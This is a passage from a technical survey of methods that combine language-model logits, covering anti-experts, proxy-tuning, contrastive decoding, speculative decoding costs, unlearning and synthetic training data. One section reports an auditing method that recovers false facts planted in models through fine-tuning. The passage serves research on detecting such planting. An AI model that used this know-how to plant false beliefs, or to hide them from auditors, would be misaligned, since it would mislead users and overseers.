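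*UCD* (2025), which proposes a closely related method, helps explain why the best α was above 1. If the pair were as large as the model being steered, the anti-expert would be identical to that model, and at α = 1 the two would cancel exactly and leave the clean expert. Small models may show the same preferences less strongly. If the difference between the small expert and anti-expert is half to two thirds as large as it would be between big ones, the right α is between 1.5 and 2. Merchant and Levy's results fit this account, since the best α fell from 1.5 to 1.2 when they replaced the 1B pair with a 3B pair.

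The two small models must also differ only in the facts to be removed. TOFU has about nine times as many facts to keep as to forget. An anti-expert trained only on the facts to forget would have had much less training than the expert, and the subtraction would also have reflected that difference. Merchant and Levy avoided this by training the anti-expert on both sets.

Other choices of pair were less successful. Pairs from the OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families scored between 0.44 and 0.59 on TOFU, below the best earlier methods. Pairs of trigram models could suppress text copied word for word but failed almost completely on TOFU, where a question may refer to a fact in different words. With any pair, the facts stay in the large model's weights, so anyone who can run that model without the pair can still retrieve them.

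### A fine-tuned model minus the original

The last kind of pair is a model before and after fine-tuning, as in proxy-tuning, but with no larger model to steer. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to audit models. The auditor doesn't have the fine-tuning data and wants to know what it contained, which may include false or secret information. The method, contrastive decoding diffing, uses the (1 + α) form with the fine-tuned model as the expert and the original as the anti-expert. At α = 1, it doubles the effect of fine-tuning on the log-probabilities.

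To help the hidden material appear, Brzozowski and colleagues also leave out the formatting that marks a chat between a user and an assistant, because it makes the model more likely to give a helpful answer. They start the text with nothing or with a single word such as "The" or "In". After so little text, the original model gives no continuation a high probability, so whatever fine-tuning added has more influence.

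The tests used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents containing false facts. There were five topics, including cake baking, a drug approval and Roman concrete, with four models per topic. For each of the 20 models, the method generated 50 texts, and another language model used them to summarise what the training had been about. A grader then compared the summary with the false facts. A score of 4 out of 5 required at least two specific details, such as a name or number, and a 5 required at least five.

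Sixteen of the 20 models averaged 4 or higher, and three of the four weaker results came from the 32B model. An earlier method that reads the models' internal activations averaged 2.42, usually identifying the topic but few details. The average scores for two of the models show that the subtraction was only partly responsible for the success.

| | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone, with mask | 3.71 | 1.82 |
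| Subtraction at α = 1, with mask | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| Fine-tuned model alone, no mask | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Subtraction at α = 1, no mask | 3.60 | 3.96 |

Subtraction helped in every case. The plausibility mask helped the small model but hurt the large one, perhaps because it removed tokens that carried the planted facts before subtraction could raise them. The mask also accounts for much of the 32B model's low score without subtraction, which Brzozowski and colleagues emphasize. Without subtraction, the model scored 1.82 with the mask and 3.13 without it.

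The method also unexpectedly recovered a fictional expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to plant. She appeared in texts about all five topics, in roles that included baking researcher, drug regulator and archaeological chemist, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had reused the name when writing the training documents. On four topics, she appeared in 44.1% of the documents and 30.5% of the recovered texts. On cake baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the recovered texts. An auditor therefore can't infer how common something was in the training data from how often it appears in the output.

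Brzozowski and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on four existing datasets of causal and temporal reasoning questions. The method identified all four, even when the researchers had trained one model on a mixture of them. It was worse at detecting whether the training answers had included written reasoning, which it recognized in two of five cases.

In all these tests, the grader knew the right answer. A real auditor would have to decide which recovered details came from the training data and which the model had made up. The fine-tuning was also narrow, and training on a broad mixture of tasks might leave no single topic for vague openings to bring out. Finally, the auditor needs the full logits from both the original and the fine-tuned model, which rules out services that return only the top few probabilities.

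## Choosing the strength, controlling errors and paying for extra models

Almost all the methods described so far use one strength α for every token. Researchers usually choose it by trying several values, and the best value depends on the task and the models. In O'Brien and Lewis's tests on arithmetic word problems, for example, a strength of 1 raised the 30B LLaMA model's accuracy from 35.2% to 42.0% but made the 65B model less accurate.

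### Why one strength does not suit every token

The right strength also varies within an answer. An untuned model may need a strong push to start solving a problem step by step, but little or none to write "13" after "16 − 3 =".

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often the expert and anti-expert disagree in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, using three pairs with 8B experts on arithmetic problems and academic questions. At 81.1% of positions, the log ratio of expert to anti-expert probability for the combined model's top token was between −1 and 1. A log ratio of 1 means the expert gives the token 2.7 times the anti-expert's probability, which multiplies the token's weight by only 1.65 at α = 0.5. Most of the steering therefore happens at a minority of positions, and an α that works well on average may be too weak at some of them and too strong at others.

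A fixed α also does not account for the large model's starting probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible words, and fine-tuning raises the probability of one from 0.01 to 0.10 in a small model. Its odds rise 11-fold. If the large model already gives that word a probability of 0.30, proxy-tuning at α = 1 multiplies its odds there by 11 as well, which raises its probability to 0.825. A gain of 0.09 in the small model therefore becomes a gain of 0.525 in the large one.

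### Resetting the strength at each step

Fan, Lu and colleagues, in *On Giant’s Shoulders* (2024), proposed dynamic logits fusion, which resets α at every token. They assume that fine-tuning would move a large model's probabilities as far as it moves a small model's, with KL divergence as the measure of distance. Each step has three parts:

1. The program computes the KL divergence between the small tuned and untuned models, in both directions.
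2. It tries up to 20 values of α, generally between 0 and 2, and computes how far each would move the large model, again in both directions.
3. It keeps the α for which the two pairs of distances match best, meaning that the sum of the squared differences is smallest, and uses it to choose the next token.

In the two-word example, this rule gives an α of about 0.4 and raises the word's probability to about 0.53 instead of 0.825. Training methods often limit the distance from a reference model too, but with a penalty. The search needs no extra model runs because the logits are already available, and it made generation only about 5% slower than ordinary proxy-tuning.

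Fan and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B with model pairs of two sizes. The table gives average scores on five tests of arithmetic, truthfulness, trivia, summarisation and academic knowledge.

| | 1.1B pair | 7B pair |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, untuned | 29.93 | 29.93 |
| Small tuned model alone | 25.33 | 44.13 |
| 13B, proxy-tuned at α = 1 | 31.74 | 44.43 |
| 13B, dynamic α | 34.86 | 46.09 |
| 13B, fully tuned | 47.79 | 47.79 |

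With the 7B pair, the steered model's score is 96.4% of the fully tuned model's, which Fan and colleagues report as closing the performance gap by 96.4%. Measured from the untuned model, dynamic α closes 90% of the gap, proxy-tuning 81% and the 7B expert alone 80%. Resetting α therefore helped, and it also beat fixed values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on every test.

The rule controls how far the large model moves, but it doesn't measure whether the move is an improvement. On TruthfulQA, the untuned 13B model scored 46.13 and the tuned 1.1B model only 29.01. Steering with the 1.1B pair under this rule lowered the 13B model's score to 37.05, while proxy-tuning lowered it further, to 31.48.

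The method can also choose among several experts. Fan and colleagues combined four 7B experts, each trained for one task, and used only one at each step to keep the search short. The average score rose from 37.93 to 39.42. Training the 13B model on all four tasks gave 45.68, so the combination closed 19% of the gap. The trivia score fell most, from 36.5 to 22.48, even though the trivia expert alone scored 52.10. Choosing the right expert at each token was evidently harder than choosing the strength for one expert.

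*DLLG* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for dynamic logit-level gating, learns the weights from data. A small network called a gate gives each of several specialist models a new weight at every token, and the method adds their weighted logits. The weights lie between 0 and 1, so the method never subtracts a model.

To train the gate, Li and colleagues collected about 24,000 mathematics and programming problems. Each specialist answered every problem, and an automatic checker marked the whole answer right (1) or wrong (0). The specialists then processed a correct reference solution token by token. At each token, the gate, a 0.5B language model, received their internal activations and predicted every specialist's mark. Training minimised the squared error of these predictions and left the specialists unchanged.

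A gate trained this way learns to estimate how likely each specialist is to solve the whole problem, given the text so far. The labels contain no information about which tokens a specialist handles well. Li and colleagues show an example in which the weight shifts from a mathematics model to a coding model as the answer moves from reasoning to code, but one chosen example doesn't show how often this happens.

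They tested three 1.5B specialists, for general use, mathematics and code, on eight benchmarks. DLLG averaged 49.63, compared with 46.55 for equal weights, 48.29 for the best method that picks one model per question, and 40.98 for the best single model. Using the best specialist for each benchmark would have averaged 49.78, so the gate's main benefit was that the user didn't have to know which model to use. The clearest exception was Code-R1, a set of programming problems, where DLLG scored 19.96% and the best specialist 15.31%. Some tests were small. The arithmetic test had only 128 problems, so each was worth 0.8 percentage points.

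Training a gate to set α for a DExperts pair would require a different kind of label, because whether the anti-expert gets a problem wrong doesn't determine how strongly to subtract its logits.

### When subtraction cancels errors and when it adds them

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, turn the idea that subtraction cancels shared mistakes into a calculation for contrastive decoding, with a strong model as the expert and a weaker one as the anti-expert. They suppose that an ideal model would give each token a true logit L*, and that the strong and weak models each add an error to it:

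Lₛ = L* + δₛ and L_w = L* + δ_w

With λ as the strength, as in their paper, the combined logit is

(1 + λ)Lₛ − λL_w = L* + (1 + λ)δₛ − λδ_w

The true logit keeps a weight of 1, because (1 + λ) − λ = 1, so only the errors change. If the errors average zero and have variances σₛ² and σ_w², the usual rule for the variance of a difference gives the variance of the combined error:

(1 + λ)²σₛ² + λ²σ_w² − 2λ(1 + λ)·cov

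The first two terms add up to at least the strong model's variance, so subtraction can reduce error only through the last term. That term contains the covariance of δₛ and δ_w, which measures how much the two errors rise and fall together.

Suppose a token's true logit is 3 and λ is 0.5. If the strong model outputs 4 and the weak model 5, both are too high, and the combined logit is 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, which halves the strong model's error. If the weak model's logit is too low instead, at 1, the combined logit is 5.5, and the error grows from 1 to 2.5.

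The next table shows the typical size of the error (its standard deviation) when the weak model's errors are twice as large as the strong model's. The correlation is the covariance divided by σₛσ_w. It is 1 when the errors always move together and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Strength λ | Correlation 1 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.80 |
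| 1 | 0.00 | 1.26 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.41 | 5.00 |

For λ = 0.5 and a correlation of 1, the variance is 2.25 + 1 − 3 = 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5. If the errors are uncorrelated, the last term disappears and the variance is 3.25. At a correlation of 0.8, subtraction with λ = 0.5 reduces the variance slightly, but λ = 1 increases it. Even when the errors are perfectly correlated, too large a λ overcorrects, and at λ = 2 the error is as large as without subtraction but has the opposite sign.

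For a very small λ, subtraction helps only if the correlation is greater than σₛ/σ_w. The weak model must therefore make larger errors than the strong one, but in the same places. These requirements are hard to meet together, since a much worse model also tends to make different mistakes. O'Brien and Lewis's results with partly trained models are consistent with this. A fully trained 7B anti-expert slightly lowered the 65B model's arithmetic score of 51.0%, but a checkpoint of the same anti-expert from 10% of the way through its training raised the score to 57.0%.

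Tao and colleagues tested the idea on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for two passes over small Chinese datasets of legal questions, school mathematics and logic. To get a stronger model without more training, they moved the weights a little further in the direction they had changed during the second pass. EpiCoDe uses this extrapolated model as the expert and the model after two passes as the anti-expert. It improved on the fine-tuned model in 117 of 120 runs, and the average gain for each of the four models was between 1.0 and 3.9 percentage points. Ordinary contrastive decoding, with the model after one pass as the anti-expert, improved on the fine-tuned model in 95 runs.

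They then kept the extrapolated model as the expert and changed the anti-expert. Using the model after two passes as the anti-expert worked best for every model and task. Using the model after one pass often gave no gain beyond that of the extrapolated model, and using the model before fine-tuning often gave worse results than using neither technique. Tao and colleagues conclude that similar errors matter more than a large gap in ability. They did not measure the correlation of the errors, which would require the ideal model's logits, but inferred it from how close the models' weights were.

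The analysis also assumes that both models approximate the same true logits. This assumption suits contrastive decoding but not DExperts, where the expert and anti-expert are meant to differ. In DExperts, α multiplies both the wanted difference and its error, δ⁺ − δ⁻. If this error is uncorrelated with the base model's, it adds α² times its variance to the variance of the combined logits. Doubling α then doubles the steering but quadruples the added variance. Training both experts on the same kind of text helps by making their errors more alike.

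### Whether the subtraction or the mask does the work

Better scores alone don't show that the subtraction is working, because most of these methods also use a plausibility mask. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the two in vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Several methods try to prevent these errors with the (1 + α) form, where the expert receives the image and the anti-expert is the same model with a degraded input. If the anti-expert assigns just as high a probability to a sink in a kitchen photo, the model is probably predicting the sink because kitchens usually have one.

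Chen and colleagues first ran four such methods with and without the mask. With the subtraction unchanged, adding the mask reduced mentions of nonexistent objects in image descriptions and improved scores on yes-or-no questions for all four. Some of the improvement that earlier papers credited to subtraction may therefore come from removing unlikely tokens.

Chen and colleagues then tested the subtraction without the mask on LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each of 2,000 images, the model had to choose which of five objects was present. They measured how much the difference between expert and anti-expert logits favoured the right answer over the four wrong ones. A positive number means subtraction helps the right answer, and α multiplies the effect.

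| Method | Anti-expert's input | Average shift toward the right answer | Questions shifted the right way | Accuracy at α = 1 | Accuracy at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | | | | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | Image with noise added | −0.029 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | Instruction to act confused | 0.393 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | Parts of the image with the least attention | 1.279 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
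| AvisC | Parts of the image with unusually high attention | 3.254 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Three of the four subtractions favoured the right answer without a mask. VCD's did not, so its good results elsewhere may be due more to the mask. The table also shows that a larger α is safe when the subtraction almost always pushes in the right direction, as it did for ICD and AvisC, which became more accurate when α was tripled. At α = 1, SID corrected 288 wrong answers but made 81 right ones wrong, and tripling α amplified both effects.

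A method that works on one model may fail on another. On InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B, ICD lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%. The test also measures how well a model chooses an answer letter, which is simpler than writing a description. AvisC gave excellent results on single choices, but when LLaVA described images freely, 48.0% of its descriptions contained a false object with AvisC, compared with 46.4% without it. Chen and colleagues trace part of the increase to the text already generated with AvisC. When they gave openings generated with AvisC to the unsteered model, its rate of false objects rose from 21.26% to 23.28%.

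In text-only reasoning, O'Brien and Lewis tested the mask without subtraction on arithmetic problems. The mask alone helped when the model sampled one solution per problem, because it removed unlikely tokens. It gave no benefit when they sampled many solutions and took the most common answer, though using the mask with subtraction still helped.

### Shared vocabularies and access to logits

The models must share a vocabulary, so most of the experiments take them all from one family, but a family may have no small model that suits the task. Methods that run one model with two prompts avoid this problem. Other methods translate between vocabularies. The byte-level method of Hayase and colleagues is exact, but a seven-letter English word takes seven choices instead of one or two. Zhang and colleagues match tokens by spelling, but the matched tokens may differ in meaning or length. DLLG works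 only with models that share a tokenizer, and Li and colleagues leave different vocabularies to future work.

Access to the logits can be a harder limit, because it depends on the company that runs the model. OpenAI provided log-probabilities for 100 tokens when Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3, but for only five in the later tests on GPT-3.5. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Logits Are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* that token logits were not available for commercial closed models, and urged companies to provide them.

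For anything longer than a multiple-choice answer, a list of five tokens acts as a very strict cutoff on which tokens can be chosen. The program must also choose each token itself and send the extended text back, so a 500-token answer could take 500 requests.

Hiranandani and colleagues train a separate model on a small amount of data for one task and use it to reweight a closed model's token probabilities. This needs only one additional model, but it requires fuller access to the closed model, including its logits. A company could run any of these methods on its own servers without showing customers the logits.

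### The cost of extra models

Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so the computation added by extra models should depend on their size. By this estimate, adding two 124-million-parameter experts to GPT-2 Large, as in the smallest DExperts setup, increases computation by 32%. Adding two experts as large as the base model triples it. O'Brien and Lewis calculated that running a 1.5B model beside a 65B one adds only 2.3% to the computation per token. Contrastive decoding also made the answers slightly longer, which brought the total increase to 3.25%.

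Actual running times can be much worse. Fan and colleagues timed Llama 2 13B on 1,000 questions on one graphics processor.

| | Training on 1,000 examples | Answering 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, fully tuned | 1,176 s | 60 s |
| 13B, proxy-tuned with a 1.1B pair | 128 s | 142 s |
| 13B, dynamic α with a 1.1B pair | 128 s | 150 s |
| 13B, proxy-tuned with a 7B pair | 588 s | 158 s |
| 13B, dynamic α with a 7B pair | 588 s | 166 s |

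The 1.1B pair adds about 17% to the arithmetic but makes answering take 2.4 times as long. Fan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to running several models and passing data between them at every token. Small models are also slower than their size suggests. In 2026, Liu and colleagues measured 6.95 milliseconds per step for an 8B Llama model and 3.83 for a 1B model, so the smaller model took more than half as long with an eighth of the parameters.

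Steering shortens training but makes every answer slower. With the 7B pair, proxy-tuning saved 588 seconds per 1,000 training examples but took 98 seconds longer per 1,000 answers. The extra time cancels the saving after about 6,000 answers for every 1,000 training examples. Steering is therefore more attractive for experiments, or for a large model that a user can't train, than for a busy service. Running the models at the same time on separate processors would reduce the delay but not the hardware needed.

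Speculative decoding can recover some of the lost time. A fast drafter proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. The program accepts each proposed token with a probability equal to the large model's probability for it divided by the drafter's, or always if the ratio is above 1. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. This procedure gives exactly the same distribution of texts as the large model alone, so a poor drafter slows generation without making the text worse.

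In contrastive decoding, the draft has to pass a check against the combined distribution, so both the expert and the anti-expert must score it. Earlier methods also used the anti-expert as the drafter. It is already loaded, but it is slow for a drafter, and the formula pushes the final text away from tokens to which the anti-expert gives high probability. In decoupled contrastive decoding, Liu and colleagues instead used EAGLE3, a small add-on trained to predict the expert's output, as the drafter and kept the anti-expert only for checking.

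The new drafter took about 0.6 milliseconds per token, compared with 3.5 to 7.4 for the anti-experts. On academic questions with the Llama pair, an average of 1.44 of its five proposed tokens passed the check, compared with 2.45 of the anti-expert's. Decoding with the new drafter was still faster overall, at 1.50 times the speed of ordinary contrastive decoding, compared with 1.34 times when the anti-expert did the drafting. Averaged over four tasks, the new drafter's speedup was 1.65 to 1.95 times for the 8B models and about 2 times for a 70B model.

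Liu and colleagues also tried training a drafter to imitate the combined distribution. This increased the number of accepted tokens in only one of four settings, and by less than 1%. At most positions, the anti-expert changes the distribution so little that the drafter's errors matter more.

Their tests covered pairs of models, not the three in DExperts, but the same check works for any distribution the program can compute. A third model would add checking time to every draft. Even with two models, the subtraction slows generation. The expert using the same drafter without an anti-expert was about 1.5 times as fast as the decoupled method on arithmetic problems and 1.3 times as fast on academic questions.

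## Training through a logit sum, and writing training data with one

The methods described so far combine logits only while generating text. Researchers have also used the summed logits to train models, in two ways that need no reward. In the first, they compute the training loss on the combined logits of a frozen model and a trainable one. In the second, they generate text with the combined model and train another model on it.

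### What a model learns inside a sum

Training on text normally lowers the loss −log p(y), where y is the token that actually comes next. Suppose a frozen model with logits f and a trainable model with logits t share a vocabulary, and let p̂ be the softmax of f + t. Training through the sum lowers −log p̂(y) instead. The gradient of this loss for the trainable model's logit for token i is

p̂(i) − target(i)

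where the target is 1 for token y and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against its gradient, which raises the right token and lowers the rest. Ordinary training has the same gradient, but with the trainable model's own probabilities in place of p̂.

If the trainable model starts with equal logits for all tokens, p̂ is at first the frozen model's distribution. Where the frozen model gives the right token a probability of 0.95, the gradient for that token is −0.05, and training changes little. Where the frozen model gives it 0.02, the gradient is −0.98. If the trainable model were trained by itself with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the gradient would start at almost −1 in both cases. Inside the sum, the trainable model learns mostly from the tokens that the frozen model gets wrong.

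Averaged over many examples with the same preceding text, the gradient reaches zero when p̂ equals q, the frequency of each token in the data. Writing p_f for the frozen model's probabilities, the trainable model's logits are then

t(i) = log q(i) − log p_f(i) + constant

This is a log ratio, which DExperts needs two models to produce. In the hotel example, the base model gave "friendly", "rude" and "waiting" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If their frequencies in the training data are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, the ratios of frequency to base probability are 1.6, 0.17 and 0.75. Used alone, the trained model would give "waiting" a probability of 0.30, twice its frequency in the data. The trained model corrects the frozen model well but is a poor language model on its own, so it matters which of the two models the researchers keep.

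| Method | Frozen | Trained | Used afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary tuning | Large model | Small added model | Both |
| Cross-model control | Large model | Small added model | The small model, with other large models too |
| Product-of-experts debiasing | Biased model | Main model | The main model alone |
| Offset unlearning | Large model and a small one | Copy of the small model | All three |
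| Unlearning by logit difference | Large model | Small assistant, on its own loss | Both, with the assistant subtracted |

### Keeping the small model

Zeldes, Padnos and colleagues at AI21 Labs introduced auxiliary tuning in *Technical Report* (2020). Their added model receives an input that the frozen model does not, such as a keyword that the text should contain. By Bayes' rule, a token's probability given the keyword is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability of the keyword given that token. The frozen model supplies the first factor, so the added model has to learn only the second. GeDi uses the same division but trains its small model separately.

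In one example, the text began "My salary is really low" and had to include "nevertheless". Zeldes and colleagues compared their method, which uses a frozen model, with a model trained from scratch to read the keyword before the text. Both included the keyword about equally often, but their method produced fluent text much earlier in training. The model trained from scratch is a weak baseline, because the frozen model could already write. Fine-tuning the frozen model directly would have been a stronger baseline.

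Four years later, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cross-model Control* that the small model can also work with large models it never trained with. They trained a 110-million-parameter model with its logits added to those of the frozen, untuned Llama 2 7B, using 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-4. They then added the small model's logits to those of three other untuned models. The table gives the percentage of 805 responses that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

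| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4.22 | 5.34 | 11.55 | 6.83 |
| Proxy-tuned with a 110M pair | 8.47 | 10.47 | 8.59 | – |
| Cross-model control, 110M | 30.41 | 39.04 | 49.81 | 33.29 |
| Tuned directly with LoRA | 68.18 | 75.16 | – | 79.91 |

Proxy-tuning did badly here because its small expert had to learn to answer instructions by itself, which is hard for a model of that size. A model of the same size trained inside the sum had to learn only how to change Llama's predictions, but it still closed just 36% to 48% of the gap to LoRA in the three cases with a LoRA result.

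The transfer depends on instruction tuning having similar effects on different models. Wu and colleagues compared how tuning changed the logits in pairs of models. The average distance between the changes was 0.66 to 1.05 when both models had trained on the same instructions, and 3.4 to 4.8 when one had trained on arithmetic instead. Mistral has a different vocabulary, so they matched each token to the one with the closest spelling, considering only pairs where one token is a prefix of the other. For example, "ultimate" is matched with "ultimately" and not with "estimate".

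Wu and colleagues also found that adjusting α can make up for too much or too little training. Doubling α raised an undertrained model's win rate from 54% to 64%, and lowering α to 0.75 raised an overtrained model's from 48% to 64%. These tests used only the first 50 prompts, which were much easier than the rest. The standard version for Llama 2 7B won 54% of them but only 30% of the full set.

### Discarding the frozen model

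Training through a logit sum can also make a model rely less on biases in its data. A model that answers questions about images may learn that "tennis" is the usual answer to questions beginning "What sport" and stop using the image. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first trained a deliberately biased model that saw only the type of question. They froze it, trained the main model through the sum of the two models' logits, and then used the main model alone.

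When the biased model confidently predicts the right answer, the gradient is small, so the main model learns little of the same shortcut. In terms of the earlier formula, the main model learns the log ratio between the data and the biased model's predictions. Discarding the biased model after training therefore has much the same effect as subtracting an anti-expert, but only one model has to run.

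Clark and colleagues tested this on questions about images, split so that the most common answers differed between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Ordinary training reached 39.18% accuracy, and the simple sum only 39.93%. Letting the main model learn how strongly to weight the biased model for each question raised accuracy to 48.69%. Adding a penalty that stopped it from ignoring the biased model raised accuracy to 52.05%. But Clark and colleagues chose the size of this penalty using the test data, so the last figure is probably too high.

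Training with the simple sum can bias the main model in the opposite direction from the biased model, as an experiment with artificial data shows. The task was to choose one of three labels for a pair of sentences. One marker in the text usually indicated the right label, and a second marker showed when the first was unreliable. The biased model had access only to the first marker. When the first marker was unreliable, the main model learned to subtract the biased model's expected output, which made the sum more accurate. The main model still made this correction when used alone, so it gave the label indicated by the first marker an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it 33%. Learning a separate weight for each example raised this average to 34.5%, because the main model could set the biased model's weight to zero instead of cancelling its output.

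Removing a shortcut also lowers accuracy where the shortcut works. On a reading test with misleading sentences added to the passages, the best version raised the score from 42.54 to 51.84, but on ordinary passages it lowered the score from 80.61 to 75.94. Clark and colleagues point out that the main model gets less training on examples that the biased model already solves, even though the main model could have learned to solve them properly.

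This method requires someone to identify the bias in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) drops that requirement by training a weak model on the whole task, freezing it, and training the main model through the sum of their logits. Whatever the weak model learns then counts as bias. But some easy patterns are correct, and the main model gets less training signal for those too.

### Training a term that removes knowledge

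Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used the proxy-tuning formula to make a model forget. The base was a 13B Llama 2 chat model that had learned TOFU's invented facts, and the expert and anti-expert were two copies of the 7B chat model. The copies were identical at first, so the difference between their logits was zero. Huang and colleagues then trained one copy through the sum and kept the other two models frozen, whereas proxy-tuning trains its expert without the large model.

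The simplest way to train a model to forget is to reverse the direction of training, so that the right answer becomes less likely. The gradient on the right token's logit has size 1 − p̂(y), where p̂(y) is the probability the model gives that token. This size shrinks as the model improves in ordinary training, but it grows as the model forgets in reversed training, so training never settles and can continue until the model produces nonsense.

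Huang and colleagues trained the model until its answers about the forgotten authors overlapped with the correct answers about as much as the answers from a model that had never seen the facts. They then compared the effect on other knowledge.

| Overlap with the right answers | Before unlearning | 13B model tuned directly | Offset unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors to forget | 95.6 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
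| Other invented authors | 96.3 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Real authors | 85.2 | 52.3 | 75.0 |
| Facts about the world | 87.7 | 80.2 | 82.1 |

Offset unlearning preserved much more knowledge of real authors than direct tuning did, but it damaged knowledge of the other invented authors even more. Raising α to 5 after training made the model write gibberish.

In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a small assistant to remember the facts that the large model should forget, and to give every token the same probability on everything else. This avoided reversed training. At run time, they subtracted α times the assistant's logits from the large model's, so a perfect assistant would change the large model's output only on the unwanted facts. They computed the training loss from the assistant's own predictions, not from the combined logits, so the assistant is an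 ordinary anti-expert apart from its unusual training goal.

The assistant used the first eight of the large model's 32 layers, plus about 20 million added weights to train. Ji and colleagues compared it with their own runs of earlier methods on TOFU, where the goal was to forget 10% of the authors. Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles one that never saw the facts, and the best score is 1.

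| | Forget quality | General usefulness | Overlap with the right answers on facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | almost 0 | 0.62 | 98.2 |
| Never saw the facts | 1.00 | 0.62 | 98.2 |
| NPO, best version | 0.29 | 0.53 | 41.1 |
| Offset unlearning, best version | 0.00004 | 0.48 | 34.8 |
| Logit difference | 0.48 | 0.62 | 85.9 |

The paper reports no loss of usefulness, but the last column shows that the model lost some of what it should have kept. The method also depended heavily on paraphrases of the facts to be forgotten. Without them, forget quality fell from 0.52 to almost zero, because an assistant that has memorised one wording may not generalise to another. Adding the same extra data to the other methods made them worse, so the data alone does not explain the advantage of Ji and colleagues' method.

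Wu and colleagues also tried unlearning with their small added model, and report better results than Huang and colleagues. With the 13B model, overlap with the right answers was zero for the forgotten authors and 0.97 for the other invented ones. A model that never saw the facts scores about 0.39 by guessing plausible answers, so the score for the forgotten authors should be near 0.39 rather than zero. The method also did worse than offset unlearning at making the true answer hard to tell from false ones, scoring 0.29 against 0.53. Even when a model doesn't produce the true answer, its probabilities can still set that answer apart from false ones.

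Reviews now group the two 2024 methods together. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) presents logit difference as the simpler of the two because it needs only one assistant model. Another review, *SoK* (2025), notes that offset unlearning requires a shared tokenizer and access to the large model's logits. Merchant and Levy's later method has the same requirements but goes back to training both small models separately.

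### Writing instruction data with the combined model

Those requirements disappear at run time if the combined model generates a set of texts and a student trains on them, because the student then runs alone. The models in the sum must still share a vocabulary, but the student can have a different one, since it trains only on the text.

In April 2026, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues applied this to instruction tuning in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*. Developers often train a student model on a stronger model's answers, but those answers reflect both the stronger model's ability to follow instructions and facts it learned in pretraining. Earlier research suggested that students do not absorb such facts well from fine-tuning, so Ichinose and colleagues tried to generate answers that emphasised what the stronger model had learned after pretraining.

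The method scored each token by the log ratio of its probability under the finished teacher to its probability under the pretrained version of the same model. It had no separate base model to keep the text sensible, so it relied on a plausibility mask that excluded tokens below a cutoff of 4% to 7% of the top token's probability. Three teachers, two from the Qwen3 family and one from Gemma 3, each answered 250,333 instructions from real chatbot conversations. Three pretrained students from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families then trained on each teacher's answers.

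The two baselines used the same instructions. One was the teacher's ordinary answer, and the other was the best of five ordinary answers, as chosen by another language model. The next table shows scores averaged over all nine teacher-student combinations.

| | Ordinary answer | Best of five | Contrastive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 45.3 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 56.2 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
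| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 42.1 | 43.1 | 45.5 |
| MT-Bench | 73.7 | 73.3 | 74.5 |

Contrastive answers beat ordinary ones in all nine cases on WildBench and the unadjusted AlpacaEval measure, and in eight on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval measure. The exception was the Llama student with the smaller Qwen teacher, whose score fell from 47.92 to 44.07. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 conversations, contrastive answers did better in just five cases, even though Ichinose and colleagues had used this benchmark to choose the mask's cutoff.

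When another language model graded both kinds of answer, the contrastive ones scored about the same as the others. This supports the idea that they were more useful specifically for training, but it doesn't show that removing pretrained knowledge was the reason. The benchmarks also use language models as judges, so a student could score higher by adopting a stronger assistant-like style without gaining any knowledge.

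Ichinose and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on the models' weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, a token's log ratio is approximately how much that change raises the token's log-probability. Training another copy of the pretrained model on text generated by choosing high-ratio tokens should therefore move its weights in the same direction. With the 7B Olmo 3 model, the cosine similarity between the two weight changes was 0.132 when the copy was trained on ordinary answers and 0.149 when it was trained on contrastive ones. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1, so the text reproduced only a small part of the original change.

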